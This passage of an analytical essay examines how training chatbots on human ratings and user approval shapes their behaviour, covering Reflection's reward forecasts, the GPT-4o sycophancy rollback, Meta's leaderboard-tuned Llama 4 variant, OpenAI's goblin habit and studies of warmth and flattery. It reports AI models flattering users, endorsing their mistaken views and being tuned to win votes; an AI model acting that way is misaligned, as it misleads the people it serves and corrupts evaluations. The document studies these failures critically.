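The frequency of a habit that appears in half of all replies therefore changes about five times as fast as that of an equally rewarded habit that appears in 5%. If g is negative, the habit becomes less common. Reflection fitted one constant on a single run, then used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would improve in 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The company used these forecasts to find and discourage habits such as rigid templates and needless formatting before they spread. Other developers have sometimes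 discovered unwanted habits only after releasing a chatbot.

### How much the win rate supports the method

Reflection's tracking judge gave the finished model, Beam, an Elo score of about 1,044, against 1,000 for GLM-5.2, a rival open model, and predicted that people would prefer Beam's reply 56.5% of the time. Human raters who compared the two preferred Beam 56.3% of the time.

This is good evidence that the judge didn't greatly overrate Beam against this opponent, as it would have if Beam had learned to fool it. But if the human test used 300 comparisons, as many as the largest of the fortnightly rounds, its margin of error would be nearly six points either way, so a match as close as 0.2 points would be due largely to luck.

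Matching averages also don't show that the judge and the raters liked the same replies. If their verdicts were unrelated, both could still favour Beam about 56% of the time while agreeing on only 51% of pairs. Reflection has better evidence on this point, reporting that the judge agreed with human labels more than raters agreed with one another. But if those labels were averages of the three closest ratings, the judge had an easier target than a rater matching another rater, because the filter had already removed the outlying ratings.

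The win rate also doesn't show whether people who disagreed with a label were worse off. A chatbot could win 56% of comparisons by pleasing the same majority every time, or by pleasing different people on different subjects. Reflection would need to break the results down by rater to show which happened.

A report from one developer can show that a method is workable. Reflection trained a competitive chatbot this way and describes how it found and fixed faults in its own reward, including a failed run that it could have left out. The report can't show which steps were responsible for the result, because Reflection changed the judges and the anchors together after the first run and doesn't compare its label rule with a plain average of all five ratings. Reflection also has a commercial interest in the model, and other developers may make different choices.

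The missing comparison would be fairly simple to run. A researcher could train one reward model on the three closest ratings and another on all of them, train a chatbot with each, and ask new raters, including people whose ratings the first method would have discarded, to judge the results. HelpSteer2 is a good starting point because Zhang and colleagues have released the individual ratings.

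## What happens when chatbots are optimised for user approval

Reflection paid raters to judge Beam's replies. A company with a popular chatbot can also learn from whether its users click thumbs up or down, keep talking or leave. These signals are plentiful, cost little to collect and come from the people the chatbot is meant to help. But training on them rewards whatever pleases a user at that moment, including flattery.

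### Early attempts to learn from users' reactions

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019) trained dialogue models on recorded conversations and rewarded signs of enjoyment, such as positive sentiment and longer conversations. The models drifted away from realistic language unless training included a KL penalty, which developers now use in RLHF.

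Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used the public's conversations with Meta's BlenderBot chatbot to train new models. They judged the chatbot's replies by features of users' later messages, such as length and sentiment. Human evaluators found that the new models improved on the original. But optimising for conversation length could produce more controversial or unfriendly replies, perhaps because people write more when they are arguing. Optimising for positive sentiment could reduce such replies.

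Positive reactions therefore looked like a safer target than engagement. But a chatbot can also get a positive reaction by telling users that they are right.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

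OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI scores replies with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

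Changes that look harmless one at a time can together favour flattery. For example, suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary reward but 2 points higher on the thumbs reward.

| Weight on primary reward | Weight on thumbs reward | Flattering reply's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 |

The honest reply still scores higher after the weights shift by 0.1. Shifting them by another 0.1 makes flattery score higher, and training then pushes the chatbot towards it.

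OpenAI knows what it changed, but its explanation of the cause is an inference. It called the explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have tested the explanation directly. It is also unclear how OpenAI used thumbs data before the update, because the first account describes the data as a normal part of training, while the second presents the reward as new. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the data in some other way.

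OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the sycophancy for a clearer reason. The company had no deployment test for sycophancy, and the results of its other automatic tests were good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But this trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which largely repeated the signal that OpenAI had just added to training, and a chatbot trained to earn approval will usually do well on such a test.

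Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI launched anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It then promised to:

- test for sycophancy before each launch
- let problems of behaviour and personality block a launch, even when user trials look good
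- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a new version first.

OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks using any thumbs-up data is risky. But using only thumbs-down data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because users may also click thumbs-down when a chatbot correctly disagrees with them.

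### Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

A public leaderboard can also make user approval a target. When Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, but the score came from an "experimental chat version" rather than the model people could download.

LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). LMArena changed its policies, released more than 2,000 of the model's matches and added the public version to the site. According to Neowin, the public version ranked below rivals that were months old. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that the site didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry as experimental. A Meta executive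 denied that the company had manipulated the results.

Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the same prompts and compared its replies with those in the released matches. On their strength measure, which runs from −1 to 1, the Arena version scored 0.97 for verbosity, 0.96 for bold and italic text and 0.95 for enthusiasm. A strength of 0.97 means the Arena version wrote the wordier reply in at least 97% of pairs. Length and formatting are also the two traits that Arena visitors favour most when they vote.

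This makes it very likely that Meta had adapted the model to voters' tastes, but Meta's announcement doesn't explain how. The company could have trained the model on people's votes, or tried many versions and kept the most popular. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site in the month or so before the release. Choosing the variant with the highest score tends to inflate that score. If all 27 are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the top scorer will appear about 20 points better than it is, on average.

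Training on Arena data can also help. In a controlled test by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of this data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as they disclose. Their experiment shows that a developer can gain a lot by training for the Arena, but not that Meta did so.

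### How a personality reward filled ChatGPT with goblins

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would let users choose from several default personalities. One that it later offered, called Nerdy, had the side effect of making ChatGPT mention goblins and gremlins more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Mentions of these creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4.

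The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy reply contained about 78 times as many as the average reply without it. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of this. OpenAI also compared how the reward used to train the personality scored replies to the same task with and without creature words. Replies with creature words scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This is better evidence than OpenAI offered in the GPT-4o case, because OpenAI measured which replies the reward scored higher.

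The habit also spread to replies that never earned this reward. During training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, and OpenAI infers that the model carried the habit from one setting to the other. OpenAI also suspects a feedback loop, in which developers train on a model's replies and so teach the habit again. It found many mentions of goblins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5, which supports this explanation, but it doesn't report a comparison run without the Nerdy reward.

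OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI had to tell the model not to mention goblins when it worked in Codex, the company's coding tool.

The goblins show that a reward for tone can produce habits nobody intended, even in conversations where the reward never applied. Users hadn't asked for goblins, so this isn't a case of excessive user approval. Goblins are easy to find with a word search, but it would be much harder to notice if a reward for warmth taught a chatbot to agree with people too readily.

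### Warmth training and factual errors

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training for warmth has those effects. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing their meaning. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites and asked the models questions with known answers about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

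The warm models made more errors than the originals, especially when users were sad or mistaken.

| What the user's message contained | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the chatbot | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

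The paper's abstract gives the increase in error rates as 10 to 30 percentage points, but this range describes only the worse cases and is well above the average increase for plain questions. That average is still large compared with the original error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35% across the tests.

Fine-tuning can damage a model for reasons unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, direct rewrites of the same replies. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so fine-tuning itself probably did not cause the warm models' extra errors. All but the smallest warm model did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the increase in errors.

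The warm rewrites may have differed from the originals in more than tone. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve the meaning, but compared only 50 rewrites with the originals. If some rewrites softened a correction, the models would have learned to soften corrections too. The experiment also didn't use ratings, so it shows that imitating warm text can make a model less accurate, which is a separate problem from users rewarding flattery.

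### Flattering advice and willingness to apologise

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

The paper's headline result is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This figure is a difference in percentage points, and seems to be the average of the results for the three datasets (48, 51 and 47). On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, so the models must have done so about 87% of the time, more than twice as often.

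Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that behaved in one of these two ways. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after the flattering version, on scales from 1 to 7.

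| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A chatbot trained on these quality ratings would have learned to take the user's side.

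Bharadwaj and colleagues found a weaker preference, with raters choosing the sycophantic version only about half the time. Those raters judged replies to other people's messages, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants read about their own conduct, or conduct they imagined to be their own. People may find flattery more persuasive when it is directed at them. If so, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would reward sycophancy more than paid raters' judgements do.

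The experiments had no neutral version, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore compare a chatbot that sides with the user with one that criticises them, and don't show whether flattery made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions immediately after a single conversation, not whether anyone later reconciled. In the live chats, the effect on people's willingness to make amends was fairly small, and some participants may have been in the right.

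### Relationship-seeking chatbots over four weeks

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examined how people's reactions to a chatbot change over time. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

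The researchers made five versions of a Llama model that differed in how much they sought a relationship with the user, from cold and formal to one that joked, talked about itself and showed personal interest in the user. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity or subtracted from it. Changing the amount they added or subtracted let them raise or lower relationship-seeking in small steps.

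At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more so. Participants didn't find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 2). Moderate versions were more popular than the most intense one, so making a chatbot friendlier increases its appeal only up to a point.

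Attachment followed a different course. Participants who used relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness when each week's conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. They also scored about 10 points higher on feeling understood, but that feeling faded. Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as wanting something more while liking it less. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so the rise may partly reflect the end of the study. The evidence that sadness grew faster with these versions is also close to the threshold for statistical significance.

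Four weeks of conversations brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health.

### Liking a reply now and being served by it later

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The four-week trial partly supports this approach. A developer who trained on first impressions would overestimate how much people like a relationship-seeking chatbot, and ratings from the twentieth conversation would correct most of the error. But people still rated the relationship-seeking versions higher at that point, even though these versions were no more helpful and left them sadder when the conversations stopped.

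Waiting may help even less with flattering advice. Suppose the user with the estranged sister adds, "I said some harsh things at the funeral, but she started it." A chatbot answers that the user did nothing wrong and that the sister should write first. The user clicks thumbs-up and doesn't write. A year later the two still aren't speaking, but the thumbs-up remains in the training data. A second rating from the user might be no better, because the reply helped convince them they were right. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair".

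A developer could measure outcomes instead of approval, such as whether people made up with their relatives or felt less lonely. This is slow and intrusive, and many things besides the chatbot affect such outcomes. It also requires someone to decide what is good for the user. More willingness to apologise is usually a good sign, but not for someone whose relative is abusive. Users often know their situation much better than a developer, which is the best reason to keep asking for their approval. But using approval as the only measure is a mistake, especially when the chatbot is giving an opinion about the user's behaviour.

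### Warmth without flattery

A chatbot can be kind without flattering the user. A reply to the message about the funeral could be warm and still disagree: "I'm so sorry about your father. It sounds as if you were both in pain that day, and an apology for your part might make it easier for her to answer."

The best evidence that a friendly tone can be separated from flattery comes from the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which varied the two independently. Taking the user's side strongly affected whether people thought they were right and whether they wanted to repair the relationship. A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on either. The researchers conclude that making replies less friendly is unlikely to reduce the harm. By the same reasoning, a developer could make replies friendlier without increasing the harm.

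In the same experiment, participants rated flattering replies 0.64 points higher for quality, but a warm tone did not significantly raise their ratings. A developer who relied on such ratings to make a chatbot kinder would get more flattery and perhaps no more warmth. The researchers prepared the replies in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that training can produce warmth and honesty together.

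The training evidence is less encouraging, but it doesn't rule this out. When Ibrahim and colleagues gave models written instructions to be warm instead of fine-tuning them, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent, so the loss depends partly on the method. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but leave open whether either approach would work.

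A developer could try this by adapting the method of Bharadwaj and colleagues, who reduced reward models' biases by adding pairs in which the exaggerated reply is marked as worse. Each new pair could contain two equally warm replies, one honest and one flattering, with the honest one marked as preferred. Because the tone is the same in both, a reward model would be unlikely to learn to penalise warmth. The developer could then test the trained chatbot on questions from sad or mistaken users, where the warm models did worst, and check whether it corrects them as often as the original did.
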